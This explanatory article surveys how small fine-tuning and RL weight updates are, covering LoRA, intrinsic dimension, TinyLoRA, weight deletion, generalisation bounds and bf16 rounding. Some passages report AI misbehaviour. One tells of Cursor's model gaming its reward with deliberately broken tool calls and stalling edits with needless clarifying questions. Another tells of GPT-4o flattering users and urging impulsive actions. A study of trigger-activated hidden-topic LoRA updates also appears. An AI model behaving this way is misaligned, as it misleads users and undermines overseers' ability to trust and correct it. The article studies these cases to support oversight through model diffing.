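# How sparse and low-dimensional fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates are in practice

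## Sparse, low-rank and low-dimensional updates: what the terms mean

A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text. They then train it further so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests or gets better at mathematics. This further training is called fine-tuning or post-training, and it often allows every weight to change (dense training). Researchers have nevertheless repeatedly reported that the resulting change is small. Some mean that most weights keep their old values, while others mean that training only a handful of numbers would have achieved the same result, and neither claim implies the other.

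Most of a model's weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which stack many layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, count four matrices in the attention block (query, key, value and output) and two in the MLP, though many newer models have three in the MLP. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured 168 matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with about half a billion weights.

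A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. Anyone who has a checkpoint from before training and another from after can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

This difference is the update. Some papers call it the weight difference, the weight diff or the delta.

### How training produces an update

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict example answers. Given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it adjusts the weights to raise $\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or word fragments), each given everything before it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, without examples to copy. A procedure gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When a program scores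 answers by checking whether they are correct, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, fit both methods into one formula. Each maximises the average of a signal $R$ over prompts $x$ and answers $y$, where the answers come from some distribution $\mu$:

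$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\,[R(x,y)]$$

In SFT, $\mu$ is the collection of demonstrations and $R$ is the log-probability the model assigns to them. In RL, $\mu$ is the model itself and $R$ is the reward. Training on answers the current model has just produced is called on-policy, because "policy" is the RL word for the model as a rule for choosing outputs. Several explanations of small RL updates depend on the choice of $\mu$. A model already assigns a fair probability to most of its own answers, so learning from them may require less change.

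Two methods, GRPO and DPO, come up often. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is an on-policy RL method that samples several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's mean. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and draws no samples from the model during training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists DPO among its RL algorithms but marks it as off-policy. The evidence for a claim about "RL updates" may therefore include DPO checkpoints.

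LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a different kind of thing: a restriction on the update, which works with SFT and RL alike. Hu and colleagues freeze the pretrained matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

$$W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than both $d$ and $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 8$, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of almost 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. On GPT-3, with $r = 4$ and only the query and value matrices adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the size of a saved fine-tune from 350 GB to 35 MB.

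Dense training doesn't require updates to be small, so their size has to be measured. The crudest measure is the norm, the square root of the sum of the update's squared entries. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, divides this by the norm of the starting weights. In the released Olmo-3-7B models, long stretches of pretraining moved the weights by 37 to 38% of their norm and SFT by 15 to 16%, while RL applied directly to the pretrained model moved them by roughly 0.06 to 0.15%. The norm doesn't show how the change is distributed, since a small update could shift every weight slightly or a few weights noticeably.

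### Three ways for an update to be small

An update is sparse if most of its entries are zero, meaning that most weights have the same stored value before and after. Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1 - \theta^0 \rVert_0}{n}$$

where $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after, $n$ is how many there are, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries. A sparsity of 80% means that a fifth of the weights changed. The model itself stays as dense as it was, since the untouched weights keep their old non-zero values.

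Whether an update is low-rank depends on how its entries relate to one another. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have any rank up to 4,096, but LoRA with $r = 8$ can only produce updates of rank 8 or less, whatever the data.

An update is low-dimensional if few numbers could be adjusted to produce it. Any fixed function can map these numbers to changes in the weights, including one that changes every weight at once.

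Three toy updates show how these properties differ. A diagonal matrix has non-zero entries only on the line from top left to bottom right. It is sparse, but it has full rank because no row is a combination of the others. A matrix of all ones changes every weight, but its rows are identical, so its rank is 1. The third update is $cR$, where $R$ is a random matrix fixed before training and $c$ is a single trained number. This update changes every weight and has full rank with probability 1, even though it has only one trainable parameter.

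| Update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Entries changed | Rank | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, each diagonal entry trained | 0.02% | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| One number times a matrix of ones | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| One number times a fixed random matrix | 100% | 4,096 | 1 |
| LoRA with $r = 8$ | typically 100% | 8 | 65,536 |

Like the diagonal matrix, real updates can be sparse and still have high rank. In DeepSeek's 7B mathematics model, trained with GRPO, Mukherjee and colleagues found 68.5% of the weights unchanged and an average update rank of 99.4% of the maximum. Some of the weights counted as unchanged may have moved by too little for bf16, the 16-bit format that stores them, to record. High rank is expected because, if 5% of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes, each row still gets about 200 new values, and scattered values rarely make one row a combination of the others. A sparse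 update can also be large. In an eight-billion-weight model, 5% is 400 million weights, and storing the update requires recording their positions as well as their new values.

Anyone with the checkpoints from before and after training can compute an update's sparsity and rank, but not its dimension, which is the number of values the procedure trained. Someone who measured $cR$ without knowing $R$ would see dense, full-rank noise and could not guess that one number produced it. Calling a finished update one-dimensional is uninformative, because every update is a multiple of itself. The claim has content only if somebody fixes the available directions before training, as experiments on intrinsic dimension do. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trained values that reaches a set share of full fine-tuning performance.

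### Splitting a matrix into directions

To see which directions a matrix uses, researchers apply singular value decomposition (SVD). A matrix turns input vectors into output vectors. SVD finds a set of input directions, all at right angles, that the matrix sends to output directions which are also at right angles, stretching each by its own factor. The factors are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. Here is a small update, split this way:

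$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.1 & 1.9 \\ 1.9 & 2.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.1 \\ -0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix maps the input (1, 1) to (4, 4), which is four times as long, and (1, −1) to (0.2, −0.2), which is a fifth as long. So its singular values are 4 and 0.2, and it has rank 2, the most a matrix of this size can have. The matrix's energy is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values, 16 + 0.04. The first direction therefore holds 99.75% of the energy. Dropping the second changes each entry by only 0.1 and leaves the closest rank-1 matrix to the original in squared error.

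An update can therefore be full rank and still lie almost entirely in one direction. The example is a reason for caution about treating a low-rank update as a sign of a small, targeted change and a full-rank one as a sign of a diffuse change, as people tend to do. Altaf found a milder case in an SFT update to Qwen2.5-0.5B. The update had 97% of full rank when counting every direction at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest, but the strongest direction held 4.2% of the energy, against 0.6% in a random matrix of the same shape. Softer measures of rank, which weight directions by strength, are designed to capture this concentration.

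### Isolated and inspectable

LoRA keeps the original weights in one file and the change to them in another. Subtracting $BA$ from the combined matrix recovers $W_0$, as Hu and colleagues note, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes servers that keep many adapters in memory alongside one unchanged model. Dense training does not store its update separately, but the update would be *implicitly isolated* if it could still be separated from the rest of the model and from other updates.

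An update is usefully isolated if an engineer can remove the part responsible for one behaviour and leave everything else working as before, including whatever other updates added. Being able to subtract the whole update doesn't show this, because anyone who kept the old checkpoint can do that with any update. Sparsity is also weaker evidence of isolation than it seems. The weights that changed were already in use before training, and each matrix's output feeds the layers after it, so changing a few weights can alter computation throughout the model. Even a LoRA adapter is separate mainly in being stored in its own file. When the model runs, it adds the adapter's output to the original matrix's output and passes the sum to later layers.

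An update is *inspectable* if a person can learn from it what the model now does differently. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a scored task, which is to answer plain-language questions about how a model differs from its fine-tuned version, given both. The paper reports that weight differences are not generally interpretable, and its test cases suggest that this is true even of small updates. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 LoRA updates of rank 1, the lowest rank a non-zero update can have. Each update caused a model to bring up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt opened with a secret code. The topic cannot be read directly from the numbers in the update, and to recover the topics Goel and colleagues trained another adapter on 4,660 of the updates, paired with the correct answers.

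Programmers rely on both properties when they read the "diff", the list of changed lines, before approving a new version of a program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of reviewing 50 changed lines instead of auditing a million. It argues for diffing models too, because human-written tests only cover risks that somebody has already thought of. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace "model diffing", judging a model's safety by how it has changed since the last deployed version, to a team at OpenAI in 2018.

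Such a tool would have been useful to OpenAI on April 25, 2025, when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated evaluations and user trials looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Three days after the release, OpenAI began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. Reviewers might have seen the drift towards flattery before release if they could have inspected the update, and engineers might have been able to remove the ratings signal and keep the rest if the changes had been isolated. Examining each change alone could still have missed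 the problem, though, because OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused it in combination.

The case for reviewing only what changed between versions of a model gets stronger as updates become more frequent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor retrains its deployed model on users' reactions. Each cycle recalculates all the weights, and Cursor can release a new version every five hours. The team tests each version before release, but the model still picked up unwanted habits. It made deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those examples and so never penalised them. It also put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, until monitoring showed the rate of edits falling and the team changed the reward. Nobody can audit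 a whole model from scratch several times a day, but reviewing only the difference might be feasible if it were small and a person could read it.

There are three separate questions about small updates, and evidence on one is often presented as evidence on another. The first is how small an update could be and still work. For RL on mathematics problems the answer seems to be very small, since Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The second is how small an update ordinary dense training produces. Mukherjee and colleagues measured nearly full-rank RL updates, but this does not contradict the rank-1 result, because a small solution can exist without training reaching it when every weight is free to move. The third is whether anyone can interpret a small update, which cannot be settled by counting weights or directions.

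## How few trained numbers a task needs

To find out how small an update can be, researchers let only a few numbers change during training and measure how much of the usual improvement remains. In February 2026, a team from Meta, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon reported that training just 13 numbers brought a model with more than seven billion weights to 91% on grade-school mathematics problems. The significance of that result depends on how good the model already was and how much information the untrained parts contain.

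### Intrinsic dimension

The experiment behind the term "intrinsic dimension" starts from a pretrained model whose $D$ weights, $\theta_0$, stay frozen. The experimenter picks a small number $d$ and draws at random a map $P$, which turns any list of $d$ numbers into a change to all $D$ weights. Training then adjusts only the list, $\theta_d$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta_d)$$

The list starts at all zeros, so training begins from the pretrained model. Changing any one number shifts every weight at once, in a random direction. Experimenters try larger values of $d$ until the model reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of the answers right, the target is 76.5%. Papers write the smallest $d$ that reaches the target as $d_{90}$. A better-chosen map might need fewer numbers, so $d_{90}$ is an upper bound on the true minimum.

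Li and colleagues proposed the procedure in 2018. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied it to pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. For RoBERTa-Large, which has a few hundred million weights, storing an ordinary random matrix as the map would take 1.42 terabytes at $d = 1{,}000$, so they used the Fastfood transform instead. It multiplies together a few structured matrices (random signs, a random shuffle, random scalings and a fixed pattern of plus and minus ones) that a computer can regenerate from a single random seed.

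MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, and has about 3,700 training examples. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 trained numbers to reach the 90% mark on it. It needed 774 on QQP, a similar test that uses pairs of questions and has about 363,000 examples. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP.

These figures come from a layer-wise variant of the method. A plain random map takes no account of the model's layers, although some may matter more to a task than others. The variant therefore spends $m$ of the $d$ numbers on the model's $m$ layers, one each. Each of these numbers is a trained scale $\lambda_i$ on the random change in layer $i$:

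$$\theta_i = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda_i\, P(\theta_{d-m})_i$$

For RoBERTa-Large this cut the count on MRPC from 322 to 207 and made no difference on QQP.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured $d_{90}$ on six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell as pretraining went on, even though pretraining never involved the tasks. Bigger models also tended to need fewer trained numbers, but this comparison used existing models that differed in pretraining as well as size. The researchers interpret $d$ as a measure of how long a description of the task has to be for someone who already has the model. For MRPC, the description fits in less than a kilobyte.

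This work is mostly of historical interest now. The models were small, and the tasks required only a single label, whereas current models write pages of reasoning. The 90% rule is also lenient. On a yes-or-no task where both answers are equally common, guessing scores 50%. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, a model meets the rule at 76.5%, which is about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

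### How much reinforcement learning can teach

In 2025, Thinking Machines approached the question by estimating how much information training provides. In RL, each attempt at a problem, called an episode, may run to thousands of tokens, but the only outside information about it is the reward at the end. A reward with only two possible values, right or wrong, provides at most one bit.

The argument can be made precise for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. One episode contributes a change $G = S \cdot A$. Here $S$ is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled answer more likely, and $A$ is the advantage, the amount by which the answer's reward beat the average. $S$ depends on the model and on what it happened to write. Given the training so far, it contains nothing about which answers earn reward. Everything the model learns about the reward function $R$ therefore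 has to pass through the single number $A$:

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B$$

The left side is the information the change carries about the reward, $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage, and $B$ is the number of values the advantage can take.

In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gives 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. A rank-1 LoRA for the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, has about 3 million trained numbers, so even an adapter of the lowest rank has more than enough capacity. Supervised data contains much more information. Language models typically start with a loss of around one bit per token, so 10,000 worked answers of 1,000 tokens each could hold about 10 million bits, although a model that generalises needn't memorise all of them.

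The experiments are consistent with this. Thinking Machines trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. In SFT on two large instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank adapters learned just like full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, and those with higher ranks did so later. In RL, even rank-1 adapters did not fall behind. The main RL runs used Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what RL added. Runs with Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems gave the same result.

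The choice of matrices mattered as well as the number of trained values. An adapter with 250 million trained values on the attention matrices alone did worse than one with 240 million on the MLP matrices alone.

The bit count limits only how much information about the reward an update can contain, not the update as a whole. $S$ has one entry per trainable weight and varies with what the model happened to sample, so dense RL can write a lot into the weights that is unrelated to correctness. This is one reason a task with little to learn can still produce a nearly full-rank update. The count is also an upper bound, since a model that never solves a problem gets the same reward every time, so its advantages are all zero and it learns nothing from that problem. Thinking Machines also point out that other kinds of RL could extract far more than one bit per episode, for instance by training the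 model to predict its environment.

### Training thirteen numbers

If 320,000 bits is the ceiling, 3 million numbers may be far more than necessary. Ordinary LoRA can't train fewer, because even at rank 1 it trains a full row and a full column for every matrix. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that can.

It builds on LoRA-XS, an earlier method that takes its directions from the pretrained matrix. LoRA-XS computes the singular value decomposition of $W$, keeps the $r$ strongest directions and freezes them. It trains only a small $r \times r$ matrix $R$ that recombines them:

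$$W' = W + U \Sigma R V^\top$$

$U$ and $V$ hold the output and input directions and $\Sigma$ their strengths. This takes $r^2$ numbers per matrix, however large the matrix is. TinyLoRA goes further by building $R$ from fixed random matrices $P_1, \dots, P_u$ and training only the weight given to each:

$$R = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

Different matrices in the model can also share the same $v_1, \dots, v_u$. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices in each, so training one number per matrix gives 196 in total. Sharing among groups of matrices reduces this to 13, and sharing across the whole model can reduce it to one. Morris and colleagues kept two directions per matrix in their main experiments because more made the results worse.

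Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a stated baseline of 76% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. RL training on GSM8K with GRPO raised its accuracy to 91% with 13 trained numbers and 95% with 120. SFT reached only 83% and 84% at the same sizes, and needed 100 to 1,000 times as many trained numbers to match RL.

The paper is inconsistent about the baseline for those gains. Its main results table lists the untrained 7B model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the 3B model at 76.0%. Measured from 88.2%, training 13 numbers added 3.6 points instead of 15. Full training reaches 91.7%, and 90% of that is 82.5%. The untrained model already exceeds this threshold, so by the 90% rule of the older experiments the task would need no trained numbers.

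GSM8K is therefore too easy for this model to show much. The average over six mathematics benchmarks leaves more room, and here the table gives:

| Numbers trained | GSM8K (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) | Share of the full gain in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 40.3 | – |
| 13 | 91.8 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 92.2 | 53.2 | 87% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 55.2 | 100% |

Training 13 numbers recovered two thirds of the full gain on average, but this average is unreliable because most of the rise comes from two competition sets, AMC23 and AIME24, which have 40 and 30 problems. The result also varies between models. Training 16 numbers recovered 29% of the full gain in the 3B model, and training 196 recovered the same share in a version of the 7B model specialised for mathematics.

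A more serious doubt about the 40.3 is that it may be the score of a base model, which has had no instruction training. Morris and colleagues copied the untrained and fully trained scores from SimpleRL-Zoo, a 2025 project by Zeng and colleagues. That project applied GRPO to base models, according to *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026). *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar score, 40.2, for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on the same six benchmarks. If the 13-number runs started from the Instruct version, as the labels in Morris and colleagues' paper indicate, some of the ten-point gain was probably there before training began. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the Instruct version had little left to learn, since even an ordinary LoRA gained only 2.9 points on MATH-500, a set of 500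 competition-style problems.

Their own experiments give cleaner evidence, because they trained and tested ten models with the same set-up. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO added 6.9 points on MATH-500 with four trained numbers and 16.9 with 256, while a LoRA with 81 million added 28.5. Training four numbers therefore does improve this model, but the gain is about a quarter of LoRA's, not two thirds.

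Those scores come from sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The untrained model scored 43.5% on MATH-500 with sampling and 64.0% with greedy decoding, in which it always picks the most probable token. Training 256 numbers raised the sampled score to 60.4%, still below the untrained model's greedy score. Training four numbers raised the greedy score by only 0.8 points, and on GSM8K it lowered the greedy score by 1.3 points. Much the same pattern would appear if training only made the model favour the answers it already gave the highest probability, and that may be most of what a very small update does here.

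### Deleting weights instead of adjusting them

TinyLoRA makes the list of trained numbers as short as possible. An update can also be small in the sense that it takes little storage, and Bit-Mask Tuning is the extreme case. It sets some chosen weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* introduced the method under that name at ICML 2026, and Lu and colleagues now call it Deletion Tuning.

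The method modifies one matrix per layer, the gate projection, which controls how strongly the MLP's internal channels respond. Each weight $w$ in it gets a trainable score $g$, and during training the model replaces $w$ with $w \cdot \sigma(\alpha g)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\alpha$ grows during training, which pushes the multiplier $\sigma(\alpha g)$ towards 0 or 1. At the end, every weight with a negative score becomes zero and every other weight returns to exactly its pretrained value.

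Deleting fewer than 0.05% of all weights was enough to match full fine-tuning in the larger models. After RL on GSM8K, an 8B Llama model scored 83.6% with deletions and 83.2% with full training. A 30B Qwen model averaged 58.5% with deletions and 58.4% with full training across six benchmarks. Deletion worked less well in small models. The 1B Llama scored 54.4%, against 60.5% with full training. Deletion also did about as well as full training in SFT of a 3B model on general-knowledge and reasoning questions, and in training a 7B model to use software tools.

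Which weights to delete had to be learned. Lu and colleagues started from Wanda, a standard pruning score that marks weights as unimportant if they are small and receive weak inputs. Deleting weights by that score without training never raised a model's accuracy by more than 2.4 points.

The saved mask for the 8B Llama takes 8.4 MB, making it over 3,000 times smaller than the full checkpoint. But finding it required training roughly two billion scores, one for every weight in the gate projections. In terms of intrinsic dimension, the search was therefore very large, even though its result is compact. The mask is also far larger than TinyLoRA's 13 numbers, which fit in 26 bytes.

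Changing few weights didn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested the Llama models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training. After deleting weights, accuracy stayed within a point of the original. Training a similar number of randomly chosen weights disrupted the models' earlier abilities more, and accuracy losses across LoRA and random sparse training reached 5.4 points.

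### Short updates and guarantees about new problems

A short description has a use beyond saving disk space. If an update fits in a few hundred bytes, it can't contain the answers to hundreds of thousands of training problems, so a high score on those problems has to come from something more general. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this intuition into a guarantee. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

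$$\mathcal{R} \ge \hat{\mathcal{R}} - \Delta\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the average reward on new problems from the same source and $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ is the average on the $m$ training problems, with $n$ sampled answers to each. $\Delta$ is the range of the reward, which is 1 for right-or-wrong scoring, and $C$ is the size of the compressed update in bits. The number of possible updates of $C$ bits is limited, so it is unlikely that any of them would do well on a large number of problems by luck.

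The formula gives a useful guarantee only when the update is small enough. With the 456,285 mathematics problems that Zhu and colleagues used, 64 answers to each, and $\delta = 0.05$, an update of 6,000 bits (750 bytes) lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. An update of three million numbers stored at 2.3 bits each would lower it by more than 250 points, to below zero, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

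To get an update that was both small and good, Zhu and colleagues trained a rank-64 LoRA with ordinary RL, then used it as a teacher for a TinyLoRA student. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied a target for every token. They then rounded each of the student's trained numbers to one of five levels. The student kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries.

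The formula counts only the finished update, not how it was found, so it is legitimate to search with a large adapter and count only a small one. Training TinyLoRA directly with RL gave bounds that were 15% lower on average. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) took a similar approach with a larger adapter. It reports that a rank-32 LoRA, trained to imitate an RL-trained model on 100 problems, matched that model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K in four pairs of models. The paper concludes that the adapter captures the whole change in behaviour, but equal scores on two benchmarks are not enough to establish that.

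The success of distillation also shows that the amount of information per answer can't fully explain why RL needs fewer trained numbers than SFT. The usual explanation, suggested by Morris and colleagues, is that an SFT example doesn't show which tokens matter, so the model has to store all of them, whereas a reward separates the useful part from the noise. But in distillation, a teacher comments on every token, which supplies far more information than a single reward, and the tiny adapters still did better than under RL. Another possible explanation is that the student learned from its own answers, as in RL, while the SFT runs used answers written by someone else.

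### What the counts leave out

The 13 numbers are usable only with the base model, its singular vectors and the random matrices. A seed can regenerate the random matrices, so Aghajanyan and colleagues counted $d + 1$ numbers per task. The base model takes far more storage, and it contains most of what is needed to solve the problems. Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on both the task and the starting model, which is why BERT-Base needed almost eight times as many numbers for MRPC as RoBERTa-Large did. A low count is good evidence that the model was already close to doing the task.

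Counting trained numbers also ignores their precision. Bits are a fairer unit, because one number with enough digits could in principle encode anything. Precision matters in practice too. Morris and colleagues found that, for the same total number of bytes, fewer 32-bit numbers worked better than more 16-bit numbers.

Qwen may have been unusually well prepared for these tasks, since its pretraining could have included similar problems, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. They found that Llama models needed around ten times as many trained numbers to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Kulkarni and colleagues likewise found that GRPO with up to four trained numbers changed the scores of the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models by at most 1.9 points on the two main benchmarks.

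Those models may still have small solutions. They solved only 1 to 3% of the training problems before training, so in at least 90% of cases all four sampled answers earned the same reward and GRPO provided no learning signal. Easier problems might have produced a different result. With a larger budget, small updates also work outside Qwen. Llama learned as well with a rank-1 LoRA as with full training, and the 8B Llama did as well with deletions. Only the results with a handful of trained numbers seem to depend on Qwen. Possible prior exposure to the training problems also weakens the generalisation guarantee, because the theorem assumes that those problems were not used to build the base model, and all of Zhu and colleagues' models were Qwen models.

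Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and most of the exceptions also have answers that a program can check. It is also unclear how much of the improvement is in mathematical ability. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with LoRA and RL, at a cost of $9 for the best version. They suggested that the adapter mainly teaches the format of reasoning and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. Morris and colleagues offer a similar theory, in which the model already has the knowledge and learns to write longer answers. The Bit-Mask Tuning results give evidence both for and against such explanations. The smallest Llama model went from 1.2% to 54.4% on GSM8K, and such a large jump from near zero looks at least partly like learning to present answers in the form the grader requires. But the 7B Qwen model solved 80% of problems at least once in 128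 attempts after training, compared with 74% before, which wouldn't obviously happen if training only made the model's most likely answers more likely.

None of these results shows that dense training ends up at a small solution. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained only a random 1% of a model's weights and matched or beat full RL in three models and two kinds of task. Different random selections all worked, even though they hardly overlapped, as expected by chance. If so many restricted updates succeed, there is no particular one for dense training to converge on, which is consistent with the nearly full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured.

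A search can miss better settings even in a tiny space. Kulkarni and colleagues compared GRPO with Bayesian optimisation in the same spaces, using the same random matrices. Bayesian optimisation tries settings, fits a statistical model to their scores and uses the model to choose the next setting. With only two numbers to train in Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO gained 2.2 points on MATH-500 and Bayesian optimisation gained 7.1.

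## Comparing two checkpoints: ancestry, number formats and rounding

Updates that train only a handful of numbers are small by design. Measuring the size of an ordinary dense update requires subtracting the checkpoint saved before training from the one saved after. This subtraction produces a result whenever the matrices have the same shapes, even if the two models are unrelated or the file format hides most of what training changed.

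### Does one model descend from the other?

A simple check for unrelated models is the cosine similarity of their weights. If $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ list all the weights of the two models, it is

$$\cos = \frac{\theta^0 \cdot \theta^1}{\lVert\theta^0\rVert\,\lVert\theta^1\rVert}$$

Two models that started from different random weights have a cosine similarity close to 0, because independent lists of millions of numbers are almost exactly at right angles to each other. A fine-tuned model's similarity to its parent is normally close to 1. Altaf found similarities of 0.99 or more for seven released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

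The check also revealed a false pair. The released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a cosine of 0.00 with the main version of its supposed base model. The two didn't start training from the same random weights. The developers also published checkpoints from three later runs of the base model, and the last checkpoint of the third run had a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT model. Altaf used it as the parent, but has not confirmed with the developers how the mismatch arose.

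Without the check, the mistake would have been easy to miss, because the difference between the unrelated models had nearly the same stable rank as the real update. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. As a share of the maximum rank, it was 0.077 for the difference between the unrelated models, 0.080 for the real update and 0.336 for random matrices. Trained weights have structure, so the difference between any two trained models has structure too, and this can be mistaken for the effect of fine-tuning.

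The size of the difference is more informative. The real SFT update is 9.8% as large as the weights, while two weight lists of equal norm at right angles differ by 141% of that norm. An update at right angles to the original weights, with relative size $r$, gives a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. For $r = 0.098$ this is 0.995, which matches Altaf's measurement.

Neither number is enough to establish ancestry on its own. Specialised versions of Qwen2.5 for code and mathematics scored only 0.20 to 0.60 with their real parents, because they had gone through far more training. The first two of the three later OLMo runs scored 0.991 with the SFT model, although that model descends from the third. A high cosine shows that two models are related, but identifying the exact parent requires the developers' documentation.

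### How bf16 hides small changes

Developers usually release checkpoints in bf16. This 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven for the remaining digits. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. For a weight $w$ with $2^e \le |w| < 2^{e+1}$, the gap between neighbouring values is

$$u(w) = 2^{e-7}$$

Larger weights therefore have wider gaps. Between 1 and 2 the gap is about 0.0078, and between 8 and 16 it is 0.0625.

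A weight near 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}$ and $2^{-5}$, where neighboring values are $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012, apart. The closest available value to 0.02 is 0.0200195, and the next one up is 0.0201416. If a training step adds 0.000003, a realistic amount in RL, the result is 0.0200225. This is much nearer to the old value than to the next one, so it rounds back to 0.0200195. Starting from 0.0200195, it takes 21 such steps in the same direction to pass the halfway point.

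Whether the 21 steps add up depends on how the training program stores the weights. Many programs keep master weights in fp32, a 32-bit format whose values near 0.02 are 65,536 times closer together than bf16 values. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, adds each step to these master weights, and the model computes with a bf16 copy of them. Other programs save memory by adding each step directly to the bf16 weight. The result then rounds back to 0.0200195 every time, so the steps never add up.

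| Steps of 0.000003 | fp32 master weight | bf16 copy of the master | Weight kept only in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 |
| 1 | 0.0200225 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 |
| 20 | 0.0200795 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 |
| 21 | 0.0200825 | 0.0201416 | 0.0200195 |
| 100 | 0.0203195 | 0.0202637 | 0.0200195 |

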